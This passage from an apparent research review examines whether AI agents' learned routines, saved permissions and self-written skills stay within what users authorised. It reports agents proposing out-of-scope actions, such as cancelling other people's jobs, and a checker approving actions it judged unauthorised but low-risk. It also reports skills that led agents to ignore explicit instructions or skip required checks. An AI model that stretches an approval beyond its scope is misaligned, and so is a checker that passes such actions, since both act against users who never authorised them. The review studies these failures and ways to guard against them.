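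These results are probably close to the best a scope statement could achieve, because Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key. Each one contained every limit that mattered and no mistakes. Without an answer key, a real user would have to think of the limits before the agent ran into them. The study didn't test incomplete or incorrect statements. The benchmark's requests were also ambiguous on purpose, so the original error rates may be higher than in ordinary work.

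Small differences in how people phrase a request seem to matter. When the request named its target directly, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed one for 31% of requests, and Codex did for 75%. A plain "yes" to an approval prompt usually gives an agent even less information about limits than these requests did.

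### A limit also has to be checkable and binding

Some errors remained after the scope statements were added. One main cause was that a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that reads only commands can't tell who owns the job. In a separate comparison across several models, checkers with a scope statement approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see what the tools had returned, and 4% when they could. Without a scope statement, seeing that information hadn't reduced mistaken approvals overall, so a checker needs both. For the bookkeeper's assistant, "only to the usual account" would be of little use to a checker that couldn't look up which account that was.

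In other cases, the checker recognised the limit and approved the action anyway. Codex's checker rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with scope statements, it gave a low authorisation rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually commenting that the action was small or reversible. A £40 payment to the wrong account might be approved for the same reason.

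### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec, the company's main document on how its models should behave, covers incomplete instructions. When a model works as an agent, OpenAI expects it to fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects."

This principle doesn't settle how far an approval reaches. The assistant could treat the twenty-first invoice as a detail to fill in from the previous twenty, or treat a payment to a new account as a side effect to avoid. The cleanup task has the same ambiguity. An agent that deletes a colleague's files has wrongly filled in whose files the user meant.

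Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and plays a central part in training. It states that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. Like written instructions, such training can make a model more cautious about what it attempts, but it doesn't change which commands a saved rule allows.

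Claude Code also limits what users can approve. Anthropic designed its auto-mode classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user authorises them. The user has to switch modes or run the command by hand instead. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which hold even when a user asks for the action.

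## Do skills that agents write from experience work in new situations?

Permission rules limit what an agent may do, but a routine also needs a procedure. Some agents now write their own procedures, or skills, from records of past work, as the bookkeeper's assistant might after twenty invoices. Several studies from 2026 test whether these skills still work when the task changes. All of them used automated tests to measure success. No person approved or refused anything, and no agent turned approvals into a standing permission. The results therefore apply only to the procedure, and an agent could pass such a test while doing something its user would have refused.

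### From a record of work to a skill

Voyager, a Minecraft agent, reused past work this way in 2023. Agent Workflow Memory, published in 2025, extracted reusable workflows from records of agents using websites. Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillEvolBench* that this earlier work mainly reused experience without testing whether that experience had become a lasting procedure.

In their own experiment, an agent attempts a task and a program shortens the record of what it did, keeping the beginning and end of the run and any errors. In a separate call, a language model then reads the shortened record and the test results, and writes a skill. The model is instructed to write general rules, such as what to check before a certain step, and not to copy in the answer to a particular task. After later tasks, it can revise the skill, write another one or change nothing. As with Hermes,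 the model has to judge for itself which steps mattered.

### Three tasks for learning and three for testing

SkillEvolBench contains 180 tasks from six kinds of work, including fixing code and scheduling. The tasks form 30 families of six, and all those in a family need the same underlying procedure.

One family is about missing values in tables of data. The agent learns from three tasks, in which it works out an average order amount, regional sales totals and some staff statistics. The program then freezes the skill library, so the agent can read its skills but can't change them, and sets three harder tasks:

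- **Changed context.** The user wants conversion rates for each sales channel. The request doesn't mention missing values, but they affect the numbers the agent has to divide by.
- **Tempting shortcut.** The agent analyses temperature readings. Replacing the missing ones with zero would run without an error and give the wrong answer.
- **Combination.** The agent merges product inventories from several sources, which also requires a skill from another family.

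The shortcut task is the most like the twenty-first invoice, because the obvious action seems to work.

Lei and colleagues tested ten models in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. These are the average success rates across the ten:

| What the agent had | Learning tasks | All new tasks | New tasks with a shortcut | New tasks combining skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 40.1% | 34.7% | 43.7% | 22.0% |
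| Its own skill, revised after failures | 44.1% | 32.1% | 38.3% | 21.0% |
| Its own skill, revised after every attempt | 43.1% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 23.7% |
| Records of past runs | 48.2% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 25.7% |

For agents with skills or records, the learning-task column shows a second attempt, made after the library was complete. Agents without skills attempted these tasks only once.

Skills that models revised only after failures helped with the learning tasks but not with new ones. Eight of the ten models did worse on new tasks with these skills than without any, and only one did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, for example, rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on the learning tasks but fell from 35.6% to 32.2% on the new ones. The average loss was largest on tasks with a tempting shortcut.

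Revising the skills after every attempt worked better. With the revised skills, five models improved on new tasks, three got worse and two stayed the same. But the average gain was only 0.4 percentage points, or four more successes in 900 attempts.

The average loss from the other kind of self-written skill was also small, at 23 of 900 attempts, and some of it could be chance. So the results are good evidence that self-written skills didn't help much with new tasks, but weaker evidence that they did harm. The newest models in the test were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and stronger models may write better skills.

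The kind of work affected results far more than the kind of memory. On new tasks, scores differed by 42.1 points between the easiest and hardest kinds of work, but by only 5.4 points between the best and worst kinds of memory. In communication and scheduling, no agent passed any task that combined skills, under any condition. This is discouraging for office assistants, since much of their work is of this kind.

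### Why a rough record can beat a tidy skill

Agents did best when they had no skill and instead read records of up to three earlier runs from the same family. The program had shortened these records even more than the ones it used for writing skills, and had removed the agent's reasoning. The model that wrote the skills therefore had more information, but its skills were less useful on average than the shorter records.

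Lei and colleagues conclude that turning a run into a skill discards details that matter later. A record of the staff statistics task might show which placeholder number stood for a missing value and how the agent found out. A skill might reduce this to "check for missing values", which is correct but wouldn't help an agent that didn't recognise the placeholder.

The comparison probably favors the records, though, because the program automatically selected runs from the right family, whereas an agent with a skill library could overlook the skill it needed. An assistant with a year of records couldn't read them all before each invoice and would first have to find the relevant ones.

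To test whether the skills were too short, Lei and colleagues tried requiring every revision to add or update a supporting file, such as a script, a template or a reference document. The libraries grew, but the success rate on new tasks was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than with no skill. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 35.6% to 27.8%. The extra files sometimes preserved a useful procedure, but they could also preserve assumptions that were true only of the original task.

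### Do curated skills do better?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains from skills that experts had selected for each task. The study tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 professional tasks. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

One task was to identify flood risks from river data. Without a skill, agents tended to improvise their own statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the standard method and how to run it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

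Skills that agents wrote for themselves had the opposite effect:

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

However, the agents wrote these skills before anyone had attempted the task, so the result provides little evidence about learning from experience. It is also weaker evidence about the quality of the skills than it seems. Li and colleagues examined a selection of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill took effort away from the task.

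In another case, the agent did use its skill, but the skill contained a mistake. It listed the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, so the agent converted them and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a specific warning against this assumption. However, the test was ambiguous enough that its maintainers later changed it to accept millimetres as well. The clearest success was no better as evidence, because the skill's author had worked in the same environment as the test and had written down what the test would check.

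Curated skills also lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier version of the benchmark in which scores fell on 16 of 84 tasks, including one by 39.3 points. Li and colleagues traced the losses they examined to skills that prescribed one correct but demanding method, without stating when it applied or offering a simpler alternative. These skills resemble over-general rules in Soar, except that a person could have written in the missing condition.

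### Ninety-eight public skills

The average gain from skills in SkillsBench is probably higher than most users would get, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the chosen skills scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with an average of 6.2 for public skills.

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten tasks for each of 98 public programming skills and ran every task with and without the skill in four combinations of model and agent software. On average, the agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. Han and colleagues classified four skills as helpful and two as harmful, and found no statistically significant effect for the other 92.

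Even six may be too many, because at the usual 5% threshold about five of 98 skills with no real effect would appear to have one by chance. But the two largest effects look real because they went in the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for a configuration library called Viper raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 points. Agents with the skill used the library in all 40 runs, while agents without it used it in 20 and otherwise tended to write a weaker substitute. A skill for a Python feature called asyncio lowered the share by 17.0 points.

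A skill can also help one agent and do nothing for another. In one set of tasks, the agent had to install testing software before it could check its code. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini did this in four of ten runs without the skill and in all ten with it. The other three combinations of agent and model nearly always installed the software anyway, so they had little to gain.

A skill can lead an agent to ignore an explicit instruction. In one task, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 had to create four files for automating work on GitHub and put them in a folder called `ci`. Without a skill, it did so and passed all 16 checks. With a skill that included a template for such files, it used the template's folder name instead and failed 14 checks. Han and colleagues examined the 118 cases where a skill lowered the share of checks passed by at least 50 percentage points. In 39 of them, the agent with the skill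 left out its output or put it in the wrong place, which never happened in the matching runs without the skill.

The tests caught these files because they checked the folder named in the task. In ordinary use, someone who had let the agent write anywhere in the project would have seen no approval prompt and might have discovered the mistake only later.

In these tasks, the agent also received a suitable skill, whereas in practice it often has to choose one from everything the user has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that will test this choice, with and without memories from earlier work, but reports no results yet.

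### Failures from skills that look relevant

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of runs that differed only in the skill. This can help show why a skill causes harm, which average results can't. One run used the skill under investigation, and the other, the reference run, used either no skill or a different skill with a similar description. Both runs had the same task, test, starting files, agent software (OpenCode) and model (Claude Opus 4.6).

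The tasks came from earlier versions of SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench. To get more comparisons, Dong and colleagues added public skills whose names and descriptions resembled those of the original skills. If a run failed and its reference run passed, they examined whether the skill was to blame. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 125 failures:

| What went wrong | Failures |
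|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task incorrectly | 46 (36.8%) |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 (28.8%) |
| The skill's steps took so long that the agent didn't finish | 4 (3.2%) |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 (19.2%) |
| The agent worked with different software or settings from the test | 13 (10.4%) |
| The skill's description misled the agent about when to use it | 2 (1.6%) |

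The problems in the first three rows account for 86 failures, or 68.8%. In these cases, the skill covered the right subject but led the agent to do the task badly.

For example, in one task the agent had to calculate a country's net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent with the skill divided net exports by GDP but did not multiply by 100, a step the reference run included. In another task, the user wanted to change several settings, including which language model the program used. The skill's example covered some of these settings but not the choice of model, and the agent left out that setting too.

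The invoice routine could go wrong in the same way. If the worked example in a skill called "pay supplier invoices" goes straight from reading the amount to sending the payment, the agent may skip the account check the bookkeeper asked for. Checking the skill's relevance wouldn't prevent this, because the skill is plainly relevant to the twenty-first invoice.

However, the study probably understates the danger of irrelevant skills, because Dong and colleagues only added skills that resembled a suitable one, and the agent could ignore any that didn't fit. The 125 cases also don't show how often skills fail, because the researchers were looking for failures.

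The 68.8% also depends partly on which reference runs the researchers used. In 87 of the 125 cases, the reference run used another skill. Its success shows that the agent could do the task with better guidance, but the agent might also have failed with no skill at all. The other 38 cases, in which the agent passed without a skill, are stronger evidence of harm. Only 17 of those 38 (45%) were failures to carry out the task properly, compared with 69 of the 87 (79%). Even so, a relevant skill that led to a poor result was a common problem in both groups.

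Finding the cause of a known failure may be easier than predicting a failure. When Dong and colleagues gave a language model the records of both runs and their list of possible causes, it chose the same specific cause as the researchers in 111 of the 125 cases.

### Passing at twice the cost

A skill can also waste time and tokens even when the result is correct. Dong and colleagues identified 182 cases in which both runs passed, but the run with the skill under investigation took more time and used more tokens, and at least one of these more than doubled.

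The main cause was excessive procedure, with 114 cases (62.6%). In 67 of these, the agent kept testing, rebuilding or checking after it had produced the main result. In another 30 it used a more elaborate method than the task needed, and in 17 it spent too long looking around before it started. Many of the skills contained checklists or recipes that made sense for large jobs, but the agent treated them as compulsory on small ones too.

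The skill's length was the cause in 46 cases (25.3%). In 43 of these, the extra text was in the main instructions, which the model reprocesses at every step. Supporting documents caused only three, because the agent opens them only when it needs them. In the remaining 22 cases (12.1%), the skill led the agent to use software that it then had to install or repair.

Skills can also save work, but this study deliberately selected cases where they didn't. It also counts extra checking as waste whenever a run that took less work passed the same test. The bookkeeper might still want a second check of the account number for a payment that nobody will review.

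### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

Writing a skill may discard useful details, so an agent could keep the original record and return to it when in doubt. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, November 2026) tested this approach with a system called WikiTrace. A language model reads each past run and writes up to three short lessons. Each lesson links to an explanation of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the full record.

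The agent begins a new task with all the lessons. Its instructions are to open the linked records when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks a detail the agent needs, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

Lee and colleagues compared this with the same lessons without the links. The tasks included household chores and science experiments in simulated worlds, customer service, and everyday jobs in simulated apps. They recorded average scores, and also how often each agent failed a task that it usually solved without memory:

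| What the agent had | Average score | Failures on tasks it usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

When the agent ran again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved before, because agents' behaviour varies between runs. The agent with linked lessons failed 4.5% of these tasks. From that figure alone, a reader might blame the memory for the failures, even though the agent failed more often without it.

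To find failures that memory had caused, Lee and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. They found 355 such failures across WikiTrace and four other kinds of memory. A language model compared the failed runs with successful ones and linked 184 of the failures (52%) to a lesson or other stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 of these cases, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task. In the other 73, the agent misused a valid item or overlooked a better one.

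ExpeL, one of these other kinds of memory, produced a wrong rule that a task to examine an object under a lamp was finished once the object was next to the lit lamp. The record behind the rule contradicted this, but the agent had only the rule, so it stopped too early and failed.

Wrong or inapplicable lessons caused 26 failures when lessons were unlinked and 13 when they were linked. These counts are small and depend on a language model's judgement about causes, but they fit the lower failure rate in the table.

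The links may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent that had them was also instructed to question its lessons. In the simulated worlds, it did better than the agent with unlinked lessons even in runs where it never opened a record. It also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs, so some of the improvement may have come from being more selective. Still, its advantage was larger when it opened a record, and larger again when the record changed its plan. Each task cost 1.17 times as much as with unlinked lessons.

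Lee and colleagues compared lessons from failed and successful runs in two kinds of simulated world. In both, agents did better with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and best with the two combined. But when lessons from failures had no links, the agent failed more of the tasks it could usually solve. The bookkeeper's record contains twenty approvals and no refusals, so an assistant learning from it would get no lessons from failures.

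If the assistant kept a link from "pay this supplier's invoices" to the twenty original payments, it could see that the money had always gone to the same account and stop when the account number changed. But the records wouldn't show why she had approved the payments.

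## Can a growing store of routines make an agent slower or more costly?

Each lesson or skill an agent keeps adds to what it must consider before its next action. In the 1980s, researchers who built learning systems found that testing learned rules could take more time than the rules saved, which is known as the utility problem. A system could solve a problem, store what it had learned as a rule, and then take longer to solve the same problem again.

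A single rule can slow an agent down if its conditions take very long to test. Many rules can also do so, even if each takes almost no time. Researchers working on Soar found remedies for both problems. Agents built on language models choose and use their skills differently, so their costs also differ.

### A rule that takes longer than thinking

Soar tests its rules against working memory in every decision cycle, so a chunk can cost time even when it doesn't fire. Tambe and colleagues compared how many actions Soar needed before and after learning, and how long it spent on each. These are four of their eight tasks:

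| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Total matching time after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-square | 6.59-fold | 25-fold | 4 times slower |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53-fold | nearly 7-fold | about the same |
| Farmer | 11.09-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.04 times faster |
| Syllogisms | 11.59-fold | 1.1-fold | 10.27 times faster |

In Magic-square, Soar fills a three-by-three grid with numbers so that every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. It learned only five chunks, but they made matching four times slower. In Syllogisms, where Soar draws conclusions from pairs of statements such as "all P are Q", it learned ten chunks that made matching ten times faster.

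Some chunks are slow because matching a rule is itself a search. Suppose an agent has to cross a large grid of points, each connected to four others. It finds a four-step route and learns a chunk roughly equivalent to "if some four-step route leads from here to the goal, take its first step". To check whether this chunk applies, Soar has to look for such a route, and it finds 4 possible first steps, 16 ways to take two steps, 64 ways to take three and 256 ways to take four, or 340 partial matches in all. When the agent first solved the problem, with some guidance, it considered only four options at each of the four steps, or 16 in all.

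The original reasoning could use hints about which way to go. The matcher can't use hints, and it always looks for every possible match. If each condition can be met in B ways and there are D conditions, the number of partial matches is

B + B² + … + B^D

This grows exponentially with D. Matching a chunk is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method avoids this kind of growth for all such problems.

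Rule length explained only a small part of the slowdown. The chunks that took a lot of computation to match had 23 conditions on average, compared with 18 for those that took little. The order in which Soar tested the conditions mattered more, accounting for 50% to 75% of the computation in the slow tasks. A program that found the best order made these tasks two to three times faster, but it could take up to an hour to order the conditions of a single rule.

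Tambe and colleagues found that only four of several dozen tasks in Soar's history produced expensive chunks, though three more cases turned up later. However, the researchers had to shrink those four tasks, because at full size they would have been unmanageable after learning. One of them, placing queens on a chessboard so that none can take another, was reduced to two queens and nine squares.

### Cheaper rules that cover less

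To keep matching from taking too long, Tambe and colleagues restricted what a rule could express. They rejected a fixed time limit on matching because it might stop a rule that the agent urgently needed, for example to control an external device.

In the grid example, the problem comes from storing each point's neighbours as an unordered set. The restricted version of Soar allows only one value for each attribute, so a point has one neighbour in each direction: up, down, left and right. The agent learns a chunk for a particular route, such as up, right, up, right. Soar can test this chunk by following a single path, and the work of testing it grows only in proportion to the number of conditions.

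The price is that the new chunk works only for routes of that shape. A four-step route can end at 25 different points, so the agent needs 25 restricted chunks to cover what one unrestricted chunk covered. This still takes far less work than finding all 256 routes. The experiments showed the same trade:

| Task | Run time before learning | After learning, unrestricted rules | After learning, restricted rules |
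|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-square | 13–14 s | 18.7 s (5 chunks) | 2.7 s (5 chunks) |
| Eight-puzzle | 27–29 s | 34.6 s (11 chunks) | 8.9 s (86 chunks) |
| Grid | 20–23 s | 12.7 s (17 chunks) | 3.1 s (142 chunks) |

The restricted agents got extra practice problems, chosen by hand, until their chunks covered as much as the unrestricted agents' chunks. But even without the extra practice, the restricted agent was faster on every problem in a series of 20 random eight-puzzle problems, while it was still learning.

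Designers also have to rewrite any task that uses sets. Converting one fairly large system of about 450 rules took two working days, but that system used only four sets.

### Slow because of what the rule left out

In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom found a way to control how much computation learned rules need without restricting what the rules can express. They compared a learned rule with the reasoning it replaced and traced the rule's extra computation to information the learning process had thrown away.

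The lost information can include the rules that ranked some actions above others. When Soar left out such a ranking in the earlier invoice example, the resulting chunk would pay a bill of any size. In the grid example, the loss makes a chunk slow. The chunk omits the rule that originally pointed the agent in the right direction, so the matcher explores every direction.

The learning process also loses the information that some partial matches are equivalent. The original reasoning merged these matches and handled them once, but the learned rule handles each one separately. A similar loss caused the three payments for three delivery slips.

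The third loss is the structure of the reasoning. Suppose one part of a problem has five possible matches and an unrelated part has four. Handling the parts separately means examining nine matches. If the learned rule puts the conditions for both parts in one list, the matcher may examine all 20 combinations instead.

In a 1996 paper, Kim and Rosenbloom measured the effect of this flattening. On a series of grid problems, the agent took 0.46 seconds per problem without learning, 1.42 seconds with flattened rules and 0.34 seconds with rules that kept the original structure. One condition of a flattened rule had 2,916 partial matches, compared with at most four in the structured version. In Magic-square, a flattened rule produced more than eight million partial matches and the computer ran out of memory. When the rules kept their structure, learning cut the time per step from 4.51 seconds to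 0.50.

Their final method keeps all three kinds of information. They proved that using a learned rule then takes no more computation than the reasoning it replaces, although the rules become somewhat narrower. They argue that without such a limit, a system that has to react in real time could slow down badly at a crucial moment, even if learning made it faster on average.

Losing information can make a rule too loose or too slow. According to Kim and Rosenbloom, a large loss makes the rule incorrect, while a smaller loss may leave it correct but slow to run.

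### When does a rule pay for itself?

A rule that takes little effort to use may still not be worth keeping, because the agent may test it thousands of times for each time it applies. In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) described this problem in PRODIGY, another system that learned from its own solutions. They wrote that a learned rule is effective only if the total benefit of applying it outweighs the total effort of testing whether it applies.

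Minton's 1988 book on PRODIGY, *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, turned this condition into a formula:

U = s × f − m

Here s is the average time the rule saves when it applies, f is the share of tests in which it applies, and m is the average cost of a test. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds on 2% of steps and costs 5 milliseconds to test on every step:

U = 200 × 0.02 − 5 = −1 millisecond per step

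Over 10,000 steps, the rule saves 40 seconds, but testing whether it applies takes 50. It would break even if it applied on 2.5% of steps, or if each test took 4 milliseconds.

The value of a rule also depends on what the system already contains, so the paper *COMPOSER* defines a rule's utility as the change that results from adding it to a particular planner. Suppose two rules each save 200 milliseconds on the same 5% of steps and take 5 milliseconds to test on every step. Either rule alone saves an average of 5 milliseconds per step, after subtracting the testing time. If the system keeps both, the second rule adds another 5 milliseconds of testing and saves nothing, so the pair saves no time overall. Two skills for the same job can waste an agent's effort in the same way.

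Minton's formula measures only time, which suits a system that searches for solutions to puzzles. Using it in the invoice assistant would be dangerous. A payment rule without an account check takes less time to test and applies to more invoices, so it would score higher than a rule with the check.

A fairer calculation would include the cost of mistakes. In Yan's simulated day, people who approved every action took about eight seconds per prompt. If the bookkeeper's time is worth £20 an hour, skipping one such prompt saves about 4p. At that rate, a wrong payment of £480 that she would have stopped wipes out the savings from about 10,800 skipped prompts. If she takes two minutes to check an invoice properly, the routine breaks even at one such mistake in 720 payments. But if she approves everything without reading it, skipping her approval loses very little, because she wouldn't have stopped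 the bad payment anyway.

### Ten thousand rules

Even rules that each take little computation can slow an agent down when there are many of them. In the grid experiment, the 142 restricted chunks together roughly doubled the time per action. Researchers call this the *average growth effect*, and it could become serious for a system that never stops learning.

In 1992, Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell tested this with Dispatcher-Soar, a program that found ways to get messages to the right people in an organisation. A typical request was to reach everyone involved in marketing for a certain project. The program had to look up the organisation's 61 people and their connections in an outside database. It began with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving a sequence of 200 problems.

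The researchers expected matching to become slower. But the number of partial matches that Soar had to update in each decision cycle didn't increase, even though the network that stored the rules had grown eightfold, and they couldn't explain why. The total time per decision cycle did rise. It started at 1.28 seconds and grew by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks. That time included matching, building new chunks and other work, and the researchers couldn't tell which caused the increase.

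Learning was still clearly worthwhile. On ten test problems outside the 200, the program needed only a seventh as many decision cycles after learning as before. Each cycle took about 37% longer, so it probably solved them about five times faster.

Most of the chunks contributed nothing to this, at least during the experiment, because only 10.3% ever fired on a later problem. Some had little chance to because the program learned them near the end, and others never fired because a more general chunk solved the problem first. Later chunks helped less and less, but the program kept adding chunks at a steady rate of about one every six decision cycles.

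In later tests, *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) found that standard rule-matching methods slowed down as systems learned more rules, partly because each change to working memory affected more of them. That may help explain Dispatcher-Soar's slower cycles, since a change in Soar could affect many rules without creating any new partial matches. With an improved matcher, two systems learned more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) reported that a further improvement achieved the same result in five of seven test systems.

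### What a skill costs a language model

A language model usually chooses a skill by reading the descriptions of all available skills, because it has no matcher that tests exact conditions. It then has to work out each tool call from the instructions and the results so far.

Every call to the model includes the text that has accumulated, so the number of tokens used depends heavily on how many calls a task takes. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, found that agents typically needed 14 calls to complete a request with a skill. Suppose a skill's description takes up 50 tokens. Over 14 calls, it adds 700 tokens to each request, whether or not the agent uses the skill. If using the skill saves 20,000 tokens, then by Minton's formula the agent must use it in 3.5% of requests to break even. A library of 200 such skills would add 140,000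 tokens to every request. The cost would be lower than this suggests, because model providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next.

Following a skill can take much more time and many more tokens than choosing it. Much of this work is mechanical, such as copying a file name from one command to another. Dong and colleagues examined skills that at least doubled the time or tokens needed for a task. They attributed the increase to unnecessary steps more often than to long instructions.

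### Compiling the mechanical steps

Ni and colleagues tried to avoid this repeated work by turning parts of a skill into programs. At first, they had a model write the programs from the skill and the request alone, before anyone had run the task. They tested this on SkillsBench, the set of professional tasks described earlier, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

Running the task with these programs took 29% fewer tokens on average. But writing the programs also took tokens, and with those included, the average was 24% higher than with the ordinary skill. The programs often contained wrong guesses about details the model could have learned only by running the task. On 32 of the 84 tasks, a program visibly failed and the agent had to recover. On another ten, a program returned a wrong answer without reporting an error.

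Their second method, SkillCache, starts with a record of one completed run. In a separate session, the model that did the task reads the record and combines successive mechanical steps into programs. It leaves steps that need judgement in ordinary language and marks values that may change between requests, such as a file name, as inputs. On later runs, a small controlling program runs the compiled steps in order and calls the language model only when it needs an input or a judgement, or when a program fails.

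The researchers compared this with two simpler ways to reuse the same run:

| What the agent had on a repeat run | Tokens saved, Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens saved, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The raw record | 54% | 49% |
| A written procedure | 67% | 52% |
| SkillCache | 81% | 74% |

Average scores hardly changed in any of these conditions. Overall, the savings covered the cost of compiling after 1.1 repeat runs with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus. These runs repeated an identical request, which is the most favourable case.

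The researchers also changed the input data, file names or wording of some tasks that the agents had completed successfully. SkillCache still saved 70% to 87% of the tokens, and average scores didn't fall. However, three of Sonnet's compiled skills included a program with a fixed value from the first request, so they gave wrong answers when that value changed. An invoice routine with the same fault might pay £480 for every bill because the first bill was for £480.

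SkillCache also compiled failed runs. Its compiler did not receive the test results, just as an agent in ordinary use may not find out whether its work was correct. Sonnet averaged 0.54 out of 1 on the first run and 0.55 on the repeat, so it mostly reproduced its mistakes along with its successes, using about a fifth of the tokens.

Most of the savings came from calling the model less often. With Sonnet, the average number of calls fell from 23.6 to 5.6, and to 3.0 when programs covered every step. The argument that a language model, unlike a Soar chunk, can judge each case afresh holds only when the model is called. If a call is skipped, a changed account number may go unnoticed unless one of the programs checks for it.

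### Making sure the steps happen

Compiling can also make an agent follow a procedure more reliably. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) converts written skills into programs that control the order of steps and call a model only where the skill requires judgement. One example is a skill for handling American medical records. Before the agent sends patient information to another company, it must check that the two organisations have a legal agreement covering that information. An agent that reads this rule may still skip the check, but the compiled program can't reach the sending step until the check succeeds.

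SIGIL's compiler first uses a model to list the skill's requirements and link each one to the passage it came from. The model checks the list for omissions and arranges the requirements into a flow chart of operations. The compiler then uses fixed rules to turn the chart into a program.

The researchers tested this on 33 tasks involving 11 skills in which following the procedure matters, mostly for legal and security requirements. They ran each task three times with each of four models. When the agents read the original skills, they met 26.2% to 54.0% of the applicable requirements, depending on the model. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four models met 100%. With programs compiled by two other models, they met 96.4% to 100%.

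This is a very large improvement, though it doesn't prove the programs never miss a requirement. Even if the 99 runs with each model were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. GPT-5 judged each run against a list of requirements that experts had reviewed, and it could see the program's structure as well as what the agent did. About 16% of the mandatory requirements remained as written instructions, which a model could still ignore.

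A model can also follow the program and still be wrong. The program can require it to decide whether a document contains patient information, but can't ensure that it decides correctly.

For three of the models, the compiled programs used 21% to 45% fewer tokens than the original skills, not counting the tokens used for compiling. Ni and colleagues found a similar reduction of 29% when they compiled from the skill alone and also excluded compiling. For the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, token use more than doubled because, with the original skills, it had stopped before finishing the procedure.

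### Choosing from a large library

Neither study measured whether agents get worse at choosing skills as their libraries grow. Ni and colleagues gave the agent the right compiled skill for each task, and they note that in practice an agent would have to choose reliably from a growing collection. Dantanarayana and colleagues also ran SkillsBench tasks in which agents chose their own skills, but didn't vary the number available.

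An agent with more skills could be misled more often. As a rough calculation, suppose each irrelevant skill has a 0.1% chance of misleading the agent on any request, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 2% with 20 skills, 18% with 200, and 63% with 1,000. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, because a capable model can easily ignore a skill for editing photographs when it has to pay a bill, but might confuse a skill for paying Harlow's invoices with one for correcting payments to Harlow. The number of similar skills therefore probably matters more than the total.

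Unlike a language model, Soar's matcher finds every rule whose conditions hold, no matter how many rules there are, so adding rules can slow it down but can't make it miss one. A language model selects skills from short descriptions and can choose one that doesn't fit or miss one that does. Doorenbos's improvements made Soar's matching faster without changing its results. An agent could save tokens by searching its library and showing the model only the most likely skills, but the search might leave out the one the agent needs.

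However, the computation a language model needs to read a description depends mainly on the description's length, so no single description can cause the exponential growth that Tambe and colleagues found.

A long list of saved permissions hardly slows an agent down, because a program can compare a command with thousands of simple patterns in a moment. Each new "allow" rule can only add to what runs without a prompt. An agent with too many permissions therefore asks less often and seems faster, unlike a Soar agent, which becomes noticeably slow when it has too many chunks that take a long time to match.

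## What checks should a routine pass before and after it runs unasked?

Someone has to test a routine to find out what it would do with an unusual invoice. Ding and colleagues surveyed agents that keep information between sessions and found that most systems have no testing step between storing a procedure and relying on it.

The survey sorts 435 works by which stages of handling stored information they cover. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200, but validation in only 87. Most of those 87 filter what an agent retrieves rather than deciding beforehand what it may rely on. Only 72 works deal with what authorises stored information to influence an action, and almost none offer a way to withdraw that permission or let it lapse. These counts show what researchers have worked on, which may differ from what companies do.

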